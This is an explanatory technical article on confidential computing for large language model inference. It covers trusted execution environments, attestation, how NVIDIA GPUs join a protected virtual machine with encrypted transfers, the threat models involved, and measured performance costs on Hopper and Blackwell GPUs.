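# Confidential computing for large language models: what it protects, what it costs, and who must still be trusted

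## What is confidential computing, and why use it for language models?

Confidential computing means running a program inside a protected area of a processor, so that whoever operates the machine can neither read the program's data nor change what the program does. A remote party can also check what is running there before sending anything secret. It matters most when one organisation's data is on another organisation's computer, as is often the case with large language models. Few of the people who use these models own the hardware they run on, and many of the companies that build them rent theirs.

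Confidential computing is meant to protect data in use, which is data that a processor is working on. Encryption has long protected data in transit across a network and data at rest in storage. For example, browsers encrypt what they send to a bank, and cloud companies encrypt their disks. But ordinary processors compute on plaintext, so software has to decrypt data before doing anything useful with it. The decrypted copy stays in memory for as long as the work lasts, and anyone with enough privileges on the machine can read it.

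### Trusted execution environments

The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Inside it, the hardware shields code and data from the rest of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, gives a definition that follows common industry usage in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). It defines a TEE as an environment that provides some assurance of three properties: data confidentiality (unauthorised parties cannot view data while the TEE is using it), data integrity (they cannot add, remove or alter that data) and code integrity (they cannot tamper with the code). Unauthorised parties may include the host's operating system, its hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the system administrators and anyone with physical access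 to the hardware.

Code integrity matters because someone who sends a secret to a distant server wants the program there to be the one promised, not a version altered to log every message. The sender can check this through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it is and what software it has loaded, and the sender verifies the statement before sending anything. The consortium's paper includes "attested" in its definition of confidential computing, but lists attestability among the things a TEE "may also provide". A remote user effectively needs attestation, because without it they can't tell a TEE from an ordinary server whose owner claims to have one.

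The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, it includes the processor, the firmware, the hypervisor, the host operating system with its drivers and, in effect, every employee who can log in as an administrator. A TEE reduces this to the processor, the firmware that implements the TEE, and whatever software runs inside it. The host can still switch the machine off, but it should no longer be able to read the TEE's memory. The consortium argues that protection has to start at the lowest possible layer, the hardware, because a breach in one layer of a computer can undermine every layer above it.

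The consortium's stated aim is to make an attack through the platform's owner or operator economically or logically unviable. It concedes that no security is absolute, and that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the cost of an attack differently from ordinary criminals.

### What an administrator could copy

When a user pastes a contract into a chat service and asks for a summary, the browser encrypts the text, which stays encrypted until the server decrypts it into ordinary memory. A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with a number. The CPU passes these numbers to a GPU, which already holds the model's weights, the billions of values set during training.

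The GPU works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The model computes intermediate results called keys and values for each token, and the system stores them in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing power limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode because the GPU must read all the weights again for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and a single session with a long document can fill tens of gigabytes of GPU memory.

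When the answer is complete, the server turns the tokens back into text, encrypts it and sends it. While the server is processing the request, the prompt, generated tokens, KV cache and weights are all plaintext in the host's memory and on the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They can be read by anyone who controls the hypervisor or host operating system, by another tenant with enough privileges, or by someone with physical access to the machine. This need not take great skill, since administrators normally have memory inspection and debugging tools.

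The four items differ in value to a thief. The prompt and the answer expose one conversation. The KV cache is less readable, but it is still a record of that conversation because the system computes it from every token. The weights are the same for every request, so a thief needs to copy them only once. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

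### Who needs protection, and from whom

The user of a hosted language model worries that somebody will read the prompt or the answer. The model owner worries that somebody will steal the weights, which are expensive to produce, and run them without paying. The infrastructure operator, usually a cloud company, runs the physical machines and the host software. The user and the model owner both see the operator as a threat, while the operator worries that a customer's workload may contain malicious code that tries to break out into the host. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the mistrust among these three as a circle in which nobody can verify anybody else.

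NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs for such systems, leaves the fourth party, the hardware vendor, out of its circle. The vendor makes the CPU or GPU, and its keys are used to verify that chips are genuine. It supplies no prompt or model, but the other three parties have to trust it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe the worst case in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A manufacturer colluding with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake trusted execution environment (TEE), and nothing in the technical design prevents this. The conspirators would not necessarily be able to decrypt a TEE that is already running, but they could add a fake one among the real ones, perhaps without anyone noticing.

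According to Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?*, the purpose of confidential computing is to reduce or remove the cloud operator's access to customers' code and data while they are in use, using a hardware root of trust that the operator does not control. Operators have a commercial motive to offer this, because some customers will not bring sensitive data to a cloud whose staff can read it.

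The fifth role is the service provider, which offers the model to users and writes the code inside the TEE. It may be the model owner, the infrastructure operator or a separate company, and which of these it is matters a great deal.

Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a model that a software company hosts on a cloud provider's machines. The hospital wants to keep the records from the cloud provider's administrators, and preferably from the software company too. A TEE protects the records from the administrators, but by itself it doesn't protect them from the software company. The company wrote the code that runs inside the TEE, and the TEE wouldn't stop that code from copying every record into the company's own database. The hospital can use attestation to check which code the machine has loaded, but someone still has to find out what that code does.

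Suppose an AI laboratory runs its newest model in another company's data centre. The laboratory wants to keep the weights secret from the data centre's operator, and it trusts the code because it wrote it. In the design NVIDIA describes, the weights arrive encrypted, and a key server releases the decryption key only after attestation shows that the expected software is running in a genuine TEE. The operator can no longer read users' prompts, but the laboratory's code can, and the laboratory may never have shown users that code.

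The two cases can also occur together. If the hospital runs the laboratory's model in its own server room, the hospital becomes the infrastructure operator. The laboratory then fears that the hospital will copy the weights, while the hospital fears that the laboratory's software will send the records out. NVIDIA has this market in mind, since much of the data that companies care about, including patient records, is outside the public cloud. To tell who is protected from whom, one has to know who wrote the code and who checks the attestation, not only that the model runs in a TEE.

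### From small enclaves to GPUs

Early TEEs protected much smaller workloads. Intel's SGX drew the protected boundary, called an enclave, around a single process. This kept the trusted computing base small and suited small pieces of sensitive code, but limited enclave memory made SGX a poor fit for programs that process large amounts of data.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX instead protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *OTRO* that it can use terabytes of memory and run data-intensive workloads. But the trusted computing base is larger because it includes a guest operating system, device drivers and machine-learning libraries. A flaw in any of these may expose the data.

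The move to servers also weakened memory encryption, according to Allen and colleagues. The original SGX encrypted memory in a way that could detect tampering. The server designs, including a later "scalable" SGX, replaced this with a simpler scheme that handles terabytes of memory but is deterministic, so identical plaintexts produce identical ciphertexts. An attacker who can watch the traffic between the processor and its memory chips can therefore learn something about the data. The consortium's 2022 paper listed such bus monitoring among the attacks that confidential computing should address, but warned that the strength of the defences varies from one chip to another. Allen and colleagues say that with the current server designs, customers must trust the cloud provider to keep physical attackers away from the machines.

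A confidential virtual machine on its own protects only computation on the CPU, but large models run mostly on GPUs. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. According to the version history in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), early access began in July 2023 and general access in February 2024, with an update for Blackwell in August 2025. The GPU must be paired with a host CPU that has Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and NVIDIA recommends the SEV-SNP variant of SEV because it also protects the integrity of memory. Lee and colleagues (2026) name Microsoft, Meta and Google among the companies deploying confidential inference at production scale, for uses that include summarising WhatsApp messages.

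### Why not rely on cryptography alone?

Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation can keep prompts secret without requiring trust in a chip maker. With homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the prompt, the server computes directly on the ciphertext, and only the user can decrypt the result. With secure multi-party computation, the user splits the prompt into shares that are meaningless on their own and gives them to two or more servers. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes the two-server version, in which the servers evaluate the model jointly and the prompt stays hidden as long as they do not collude.

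Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are still far too slow for conversation. Under homomorphic encryption, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) needed just under 100 seconds on a GPU for each output token of Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards. At that rate, a 200-token answer takes about five and a half hours. Prefill, the processing of the prompt, has become faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a prompt of 128 private tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and in 25.3 seconds on eight. Multi-party computation avoids much of that arithmetic, but the servers must exchange gigabytes of data per token. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 cryptographic systems of both kinds and found that the largest model run under full protection has stayed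 at 13 billion parameters since 2024. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it projects between two minutes and several hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. These projections are extrapolated from smaller models, but the gap is three to five orders of magnitude, so they could be far off without changing the conclusion.

Homomorphic encryption and TEEs differ in more than speed. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the server holds the weights in plaintext. That would suit the hospital, but it would not protect the weights of the laboratory with a model in somebody else's data centre. Homomorphic encryption alone also doesn't prove to the user that the server ran the right computation. A TEE can protect the weights and provide that proof, with an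 overhead that Allen and colleagues put below 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But the user has to trust the hardware vendor and hope that the chip leaks nothing through side channels such as timing or memory access patterns.

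## How does a GPU join the protected environment?

A confidential virtual machine treats any attached device as potentially hostile. Disks and network cards can still work because the virtual machine encrypts data before handing it over, and they only have to store or send the ciphertext. But a GPU has to compute on the data it receives, so prompts and weights must be in its memory as plaintext. The virtual machine therefore has to bring the GPU into the protected environment. It must verify that the GPU is genuine and runs the right firmware, agree on encryption keys with it, and encrypt the data that passes between them over PCIe, the link between the GPU and CPU.

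NVIDIA's published overviews of this process omit many details, and most of the firmware and part of the driver are closed-source. Much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. They added logging to the open parts of the driver, intercepted calls made by the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested a single H100 on an AMD host, so their findings apply to Blackwell only where NVIDIA has kept the same design.

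### From power-on to the first program

The operator first switches on confidential mode, a setting that the GPU stores in a small memory chip and applies at its next reset. The GPU then boots through a chain of firmware, each piece checking NVIDIA's signature on the next before running it. The chain begins in an on-chip root of trust, with boot code that nobody can rewrite. NVIDIA also fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. Earlier generations had encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. With Hopper, NVIDIA added the on-chip root of trust and measured boot, in which the GPU records a hash of what it loads.

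The GPU System Processor, a small controller that manages the GPU's resources, gets its firmware from the driver in the virtual machine. The driver leaves the firmware files in ordinary memory, where the host can alter them. Gu and colleagues found that this does no harm as long as the signature check works, because another controller on the GPU copies the first file and verifies it before running it. The code in that file then verifies the other files.

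In confidential mode, the GPU also restricts the host's access. It sets aside most of its memory as a "compute protected region", and a firewall on the PCIe connection blocks the host from reading that region. The firewall also hides most of the control registers, which an administrator could otherwise read and change. Gu and colleagues measured this by reading the GPU's whole 16-megabyte register window from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of about 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero and 0.19 percent returned errors, so only 1,042 locations still returned a non-zero value. Some registers must stay open so the operator can manage the card, but NVIDIA has not published what these do.

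Servers usually have a small management computer on the motherboard that lets technicians repair the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the GPU blocks this computer from every path to customer data and gives it only basic health information. Confidential mode also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, since counters can reveal what a program is doing. Developers who need the counters can use a separate mode that enables them and keeps the encryption. The attestation report shows when that mode is active.

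At this point, the GPU is running signed firmware but shares no secret with the virtual machine. The driver and the GPU System Processor open a session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol for authenticating hardware components and setting up encrypted channels between them. They establish a shared secret by Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each side sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value. Both get the same secret, but a host that records the whole exchange can't compute it. From this secret, they derive separate keys for different engines, directions and privilege levels. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys on an H100, including 32 for the copy engines that move bulk data.

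A key exchange alone doesn't prove that the other party is a real NVIDIA GPU in a safe state, so attestation comes next. The GPU signs a report of its firmware and configuration, and a verifier compares the report with values that NVIDIA publishes. The GPU sends the report over the existing session, which makes it harder for the host to substitute another GPU's report. NVIDIA's own account puts the keys before attestation, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

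The GPU will not run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, until attestation is complete. Software inside the virtual machine then switches the GPU to a ready state. A remote user therefore relies on the GPU and on that software having done the check properly. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU destroys the session keys and wipes its memory before anyone else can use it.

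### The path of a prompt

Suppose the hospital's prompt has arrived and the tokenizer has turned it into a list of numbers. The list is in the virtual machine's private memory, which the CPU encrypts with a key that the host doesn't have. The GPU can't read this memory either, so the driver encrypts the list with a session key that the GPU also holds and writes the result to a bounce buffer. The host can read this buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext across PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. The model's weights take the same route when the service starts.

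The part of the driver that does this for CUDA programs is closed source, so Gu and colleagues had to infer its behaviour from the keys it requested and the encryption functions it called. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* supports their inference with a measurement of a transfer in the opposite direction, from GPU to CPU. During this transfer of 8.25 gibibytes, a probe on the decryption function of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, recorded 17,505 calls of about 517 kilobytes each, which matches the size of the driver's bounce buffers. The calls also show that ordinary software does the encryption work on the CPU, while the GPU has dedicated hardware for it.

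Once the prompt is in GPU memory, the CPU still has to tell the GPU which functions to run, normally by writing commands to a queue in host memory. In confidential mode, the host could read or change such a queue. Gu and colleagues traced the replacement in the open driver that manages memory shared by the CPU and GPU. At start-up, that driver sends signed commands to a security processor on the GPU, which sets up 16 launch channels inside the protected region. From then on, each batch of commands travels encrypted through a bounce buffer, and a fixed routine in a launch channel decrypts the batch into protected memory and starts it. Gu and colleagues expect the closed CUDA driver to work similarly. These steps delay every kernel submission, by amounts given in the next section.

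Inside the protected region, the GPU works on plaintext as usual. Once a compute engine has accessed protected memory, the hardware stops that engine from using any memory outside the region, so a faulty or malicious program can't simply write the prompt where the host could read it. Only engines that can encrypt may move data out.

The answer returns along the same path in reverse. A copy engine encrypts each new token with the key for that direction and puts it in a bounce buffer, and the driver checks and decrypts it into private memory. According to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), this happens at every decode step because the scheduling software on the CPU needs each new token. A 200-token answer produced one token at a time therefore requires about 200 return crossings. The KV cache usually stays in GPU memory,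 but any part the service moves to CPU memory to save space has to cross as well.

Sources differ on whether the Linux kernel or the NVIDIA driver manages the bounce buffer. Verma and Drean name SWIOTLB, Linux's general pool of such buffers, as an example of what carries GPU traffic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that the driver has its own buffers, and gives more direct evidence. A log of each use of the Linux pool showed disk and network traffic but no GPU traffic. Both groups used the same version of NVIDIA's driver, so a change between versions does not explain the difference. The data is encrypted in either case, but if the driver does use its own buffers, enlarging the kernel's pool will not speed up GPU transfers.

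### How the encryption resists tampering and replay

The driver and GPU protect these transfers with AES-GCM, using 256-bit keys. AES-GCM is a standard method that hides a message and also reveals whether anyone has altered it. It feeds the key and a 96-bit number, the initialization vector (IV), into the AES cipher to produce a stream of random-looking bits. It then combines this keystream with the message using exclusive-or, written ⊕, which flips each message bit wherever the keystream has a 1:

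C = P ⊕ S(K, IV)

Here P is the plaintext, C the ciphertext, and S the keystream for key K and that IV. The receiver produces the same keystream and applies it again to recover P.

The method fails if two messages under one key share an IV, because both then have the same keystream, which cancels out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The host could compute the left-hand side from the traffic it sees, so if it knew or guessed one message, it could work out the other. NVIDIA avoids this by treating the IV as a counter that increases after every message, so even two identical prompts produce unrelated ciphertexts. Sending a 140-gigabyte model in 517-kilobyte pieces would use about 270,000 of nearly 8 × 10²⁸ available values, so the counter is in no danger of running out. NVIDIA's software also replaces the key automatically.

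Encryption alone doesn't stop someone from changing a message. With this kind of cipher, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so a host that knew the layout of a message could change a chosen value without decrypting anything. Nertney and Mandakolathur understate this danger. They consider it highly improbable that an attacker could produce a predictable result this way, and they worry more about silent errors. AES-GCM checks integrity with an authentication tag, a short code that the sender computes from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two differ. Without the key, the host can't produce a valid tag for an altered message.

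The host could still record a valid message and send it again later. To prevent this, the GPU and the driver each keep their own count of messages, and the receiver decrypts with its own counter value instead of accepting one from the sender. If the host replays message 41 when message 42 is due, the receiver uses the wrong IV, the tags don't match, and decryption fails. Both ends must process the messages on each channel in the same order to keep their counters in agreement.

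### What is encrypted and what is only fenced off

Published accounts disagree most about the GPU's own memory. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes data in HBM as encrypted. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), HBM is unprotected on the H100, and Blackwell introduces encryption for it. One sentence in NVIDIA's white paper mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "GPU memories", but the paper describes no cipher for them.

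Gu and colleagues establish that the H100 protects GPU memory (HBM) from the host through access control, not encryption. Code and data have to be in plaintext there while the GPU works on them. The evidence for Blackwell is less direct. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) describe its HBM as firewalled, relying on Gu and colleagues. They found that a long chain of calculations on a B300 ran within 0.2 percent of its normal speed in confidential mode, which is consistent with unencrypted memory. But a memory-access test ran 9 percent slower, so speed alone doesn't prove that the memory is unencrypted. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells inference on these GPUs, also describe HBM as plaintext on both generations. NVIDIA's white paper, updated for Blackwell, presents encryption of the links between GPUs as the new protection and makes no such claim for memory. HBM is therefore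 probably in plaintext on Blackwell too.

| Where the data is | Form it takes there | What keeps the host from reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's private memory | Encrypted in the memory chips | The CPU's memory encryption and access checks |
| Bounce buffer | Encrypted | AES-GCM with session keys |
| PCIe link | Encrypted | The same AES-GCM encryption |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Plaintext | The GPU's firewall and the sealed package |
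| GPU cores | Plaintext | The chip itself |

Encrypting HBM would mainly protect against someone who read the memory chips without going through the GPU. This is a realistic threat to CPU memory, which usually comes as modules that a technician can unplug, connected by wires that run across the motherboard. Reaching HBM means opening the GPU's package, which Gu and colleagues consider technically difficult and very likely to destroy the chip.

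When the driver sends a management command to the GPU System Processor, it encrypts the contents but leaves the message headers and queue pointers unencrypted in shared memory, where the host can read them. Gu and colleagues showed how an attacker on the host could find them. The table that lists their locations begins with its own address, so the attacker can scan memory page by page for a value that matches the address where it is stored. The headers reveal when the driver issues commands and, in some cases, which kind. An attacker might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers.

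The researchers also found smaller leaks. Across 4,394 transfers between the driver and this processor, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so timing gives a hint of size. The commands that wipe freed GPU memory are signed but not encrypted, and the signals that report the wipe is finished are neither signed nor encrypted. None of this exposed a prompt or a model weight, but an operator who can't read the data may still learn something about the GPU's work. The researchers reported it all to NVIDIA.

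### The attacks NVIDIA plans for

NVIDIA's threat model assumes that the attacker controls the host. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential mode should withstand software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, and "basic physical attacks", such as using an interposer, a device inserted between two components to record the traffic. Engineers commonly use interposers on PCIe to debug new hardware, so a data centre employee could plausibly get one. The list also includes replayed data and rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls old software or firmware to bring back a flaw that the vendor has fixed. Gu and colleagues describe an even more active attacker, who may reflash the GPU's firmware, unplug the card, or move it between virtual machines.

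NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the HBM. It also excludes denial of service, because encryption cannot stop an operator from cutting the power.

The line between basic and sophisticated attacks is less clear for CPU memory. NVIDIA's stated goals include protection against interposers on the memory bus as well as on PCIe, but the memory bus belongs to the CPU, so NVIDIA depends on Intel's or AMD's encryption there. That encryption is deterministic on current servers, so it leaks some information to anyone who can watch the bus. The prompt passes through this memory on its way to the GPU, and the answer on its way back. The virtual machine also has full authority to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine defeats the GPU's protection too. A later section describes attacks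 that have succeeded.

### Replacing the bounce buffer

The bounce buffer exists because the GPU is not allowed to access the virtual machine's private memory. The intended replacement lifts that restriction for authenticated devices. It combines SPDM with two other standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware at both ends. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) defines how a confidential virtual machine checks a device, accepts it and keeps its configuration locked afterwards.

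Dan Williams, a Linux kernel developer, explains in a kernel commit that the host sets up link security and assigns the device through a trusted component called the TEE Security Manager, which communicates with a corresponding manager on the device. The virtual machine uses the same component to check the device's configuration and move the device into its running state. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD hardware normally blocks devices from reading or writing private memory, but allows a device access once the virtual machine has verified that device's identity and firmware.

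The GPU would then read the prompt's numbers directly from private memory, and the PCIe hardware would encrypt them in transit and decrypt them on arrival. The driver would no longer have to encrypt them on the CPU or copy them to a shared bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues also expect this to improve security, because programmers using bounce buffers have to decide which data to encrypt and may miss some.

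Direct access also requires the virtual machine to trust the GPU more. A compromised GPU could read any private memory that the virtual machine has opened to it, rather than only the data the driver sends through a bounce buffer. This makes the check at admission more important.

Every part of the path has to support the new scheme. The CPU needs trusted input and output, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO. NVIDIA lists the feature for Blackwell GPUs but not for Hopper, and the feature also needs suitable firmware and drivers. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU has to pass the encrypted traffic through. The operating systems of the host and the virtual machine have to handle the new steps, and that support is still unfinished.

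Linux developers have divided the work into four phases: link encryption, the TDISP procedure for locking and accepting a device, direct access to private memory, and device attestation (Kardashevskiy, 2026, *PCI/TSM*). Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added link encryption for AMD machines but only a skeleton for TDISP. Later that month, Kardashevskiy proposed patches for TDISP on AMD. Intel support was further behind. Xu (2026), in another series titled *PCI/TSM*, proposed link encryption for TDX Connect in March and called the target of version 7.1 "quite aggressive". In May, *coco/tdx-host* was still laying groundwork on the host for TDX Connect.

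NVIDIA's documents have sometimes described features as available before customers could use them. Its August 2025 white paper presents TDISP with IDE as an available alternative in one place and as a future one in another. Gu and colleagues checked the release notes for a later driver, version 590, and found that Hopper and Blackwell both still supported only encrypted transfers through bounce buffers. In October 2026, *CVM-Store* (2026) described TDISP as not yet widely commercially available. The same month, Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel had given no availability date for TDX Connect. Bounce buffers are therefore the safer assumption for anyone planning a confidential GPU service in late 2026.

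### Other makers' accelerators

In September 2025, NVIDIA's was the only protected accelerator becoming available on a large scale, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. Gu and colleagues trace the idea of a protected accelerator back to Graviton, a 2018 design that changed how a GPU processes commands. Its inventors couldn't modify NVIDIA's closed hardware, so they tested the design by emulation. Other groups have designed protection for specialised AI chips such as IPUs and NPUs, which researchers can generally modify more freely.

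AMD's SEV-TIO protects the CPU's side of the connection. It is built on TDISP, an open industry standard, so in principle any accelerator that supports TDISP, not only NVIDIA's, could join a confidential virtual machine in the same way. The accelerator's maker would still have to protect data inside the chip, because TDISP and IDE cover only how the device is admitted and the link that connects it.

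## How much slower is a model on one GPU?

Published figures for a single GPU range from no measurable slowdown to a loss of more than half the output. They differ partly because authors express the slowdown in different units. Suppose a decode step normally takes 10 milliseconds and takes 15 in confidential mode. Authors could correctly report this as a 50 percent overhead, a slowdown of 1.5 times, or a 33 percent loss of throughput, since the GPU now completes two steps in the time it used to take for three.

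The percentages below are throughput losses unless the text says otherwise. If T_off and T_on are the tokens per second with confidential mode off and on, and s is the factor by which each step lengthens, then:

loss = 1 − T_on / T_off = 1 − 1 / s

Some authors divide the difference by T_on instead of T_off, which always gives a larger number. The two figures are close for small effects but not for large ones. A 3 percent overhead is a 2.9 percent loss, while a 100 percent overhead is a 50 percent loss. An operator who loses a third of the throughput needs 1.5 times as many GPUs to serve the same users.

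### What gets slower

In the 2026 studies, confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, multiplied large matrices on a B300 and reached 99.8% of normal speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by two employees of the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, reports the same for the B200. Confidential mode also takes up only a fixed 700 megabytes of the GPU's 183 gigabytes of memory. Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead, but the speed result is consistent with the GPU computing on plaintext.

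Confidential computing does slow crossings between the CPU and GPU. Each kernel submission has to pass through the encrypted command path, and on a B200 the Confidential.ai team measured a rise from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds per submission. Waiting for the GPU to finish, without submitting anything, took about 1.6 microseconds with or without confidential computing. Verma and Drean timed submissions differently on a B300 and found a rise from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, a factor of 3.5. On Hopper, the factor was about 2. A decode step can involve hundreds or thousands of submissions, so the delays accumulate.

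Bulk transfers slow down even more. A CUDA context is roughly one program's session with the GPU. Within one context, Yin and Wang measured 55.5 gigabytes per second from CPU to GPU in normal mode and 11.3 in confidential mode, about a fifth. An H200 fell to nearly the same level, which suggests that the encrypted path sets the limit, not either GPU. Programs often speed up transfers by spreading them over several streams, which are queues of work within a context. In confidential mode, extra streams did not increase the speed, but extra contexts did, and several processes together reached 34 gigabytes per second on the B300.

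The Confidential.ai paper reports a similar speed for one context, about 10 gigabytes per second, although a later passage says 3.5 without explaining the difference. It concludes that only more GPUs can raise the total speed. But its test only added threads within a single context, so it could not have found the gain that Yin and Wang got from using several contexts on the same GPU.

Encryption on the CPU contributes to the slowdown but is probably not the bottleneck. When Yin and Wang disabled the processor's AES instructions, two-way transfer speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. Disabling only the wider versions of those instructions, which encrypt more data at once, reduced speed by just 3.4 percent. If encryption were the bottleneck, speed should have fallen further.

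Confidential mode also makes pinned memory slower than ordinary memory for sending data to the GPU. Programmers normally use pinned memory because the operating system locks it in place, which lets the GPU fetch the data directly. Verma and Drean found that pinned-memory transfers fell from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, while ordinary-memory transfers fell only from 19.2 to 15. They don't know why, but guess that NVIDIA has not optimised pinned transfers for confidential mode.

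A decode step moves only a few kilobytes, so bandwidth matters much less than the timing of small copies while a model is generating text. Normally the scheduler on the CPU requests a copy of the new tokens and prepares the next step while the GPU is still working. In confidential mode, the same request blocks the scheduler until the copy has finished. The GPU then runs out of work and sits idle until the next step is ready.

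The Confidential.ai team measured the slowdown with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on one B200. They served it with SGLang, a program that queues and batches requests for a language model. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, a loss of 39 percent. GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57 percent and power draw from 687 to 543 watts, which indicates that encryption was not keeping the GPU busy.

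### Can submissions account for the loss?

The same team tried to trace the slowdown of a real server to individual submissions. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with vLLM, another widely used serving program, and a batch of eight requests. The server produced 1,772 tokens per second in normal mode and 1,179 in confidential mode. Since each decode step gives every request one token, the step times were:

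8 / 1,772 = 4.51 ms and 8 / 1,179 = 6.79 ms

Confidential mode therefore added 2.28 milliseconds to each step, making it 50 percent longer and cutting throughput by 33 percent. If each submission costs about 12 microseconds more than usual, then roughly 185 submissions would account for the extra time. (With the rounded figures, the division gives 190. The less rounded ones, 2.27 milliseconds and 12.25 microseconds, give 185.)

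The paper treats this as confirmation, saying that vLLM breaks up its work at every attention layer and that 185 is "exactly the piecewise split count". But it reports no separate count of vLLM's submissions. The 185 comes from dividing the measured overhead by the overhead per submission, so it cannot also prove that submissions caused the overhead. The closest independent number is 181, the number of kernels a synthetic test program launched per step. The team wrote that program with 36 layers of five matrix multiplications and one more at the end, so its count is not evidence about vLLM.

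The synthetic program also fits the formula poorly. Its step time rose from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, an increase of about 20 microseconds per launch instead of 12. The paper also later attributes vLLM's 50 percent overhead to a different cause, copies that block the scheduler. The extra 2.28 milliseconds was measured directly, but it is unknown how much of it comes from submissions and how much from blocking copies.

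### Why results run from under 1 percent to 39 percent

A CUDA graph is the simplest remedy for slow submissions because it lets the CPU replay a recorded sequence of GPU commands with one submission. In confidential mode, the synthetic program lost 58 percent of its throughput when it submitted every kernel separately (eager mode), but only about 3 percent when the entire step was in one graph. Real servers gain less because they rarely capture the whole step. The vLLM server that lost 33 percent with graphs lost 48 percent in eager mode. Verma and Drean likewise found that eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's overhead during decode.

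The other main remedy is to stop copies from blocking the scheduler. SGLang can hand each copy to a separate worker thread, so only the worker waits. NVIDIA recommends this for confidential mode, along with wider use of CUDA graphs and a replacement for certain GPU timers. Serving software uses these timers to find the fastest of several versions of a kernel. Confidential mode restricts fine-grained timers to prevent timing attacks, and they can return negative values, so the software may choose a slow version.

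With these patches, the Confidential.ai team measured losses of less than 1 percent on one B200, against 34 to 39 percent without them. The two results come from different models, although the paper describes them as the same workload. The unpatched runs used Qwen3-8B, and the patched ones used a compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B, which has nine times as many parameters. The larger model takes longer over each step, so it would probably have lost less even without the patches. A before-and-after comparison on one GPU is better evidence. The patches cut the time per token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which the paper says matches normal mode. The patched server lost more on some combinations of long prompts and long answers, up to 6.5 percent.

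Some models lose little even without the patches. Nemotron-3-Super-120B lost 1.7 to 2.8 percent in confidential mode because SGLang already turns off overlapping of steps for this model. Each of the model's steps depends on a state left by the previous one.

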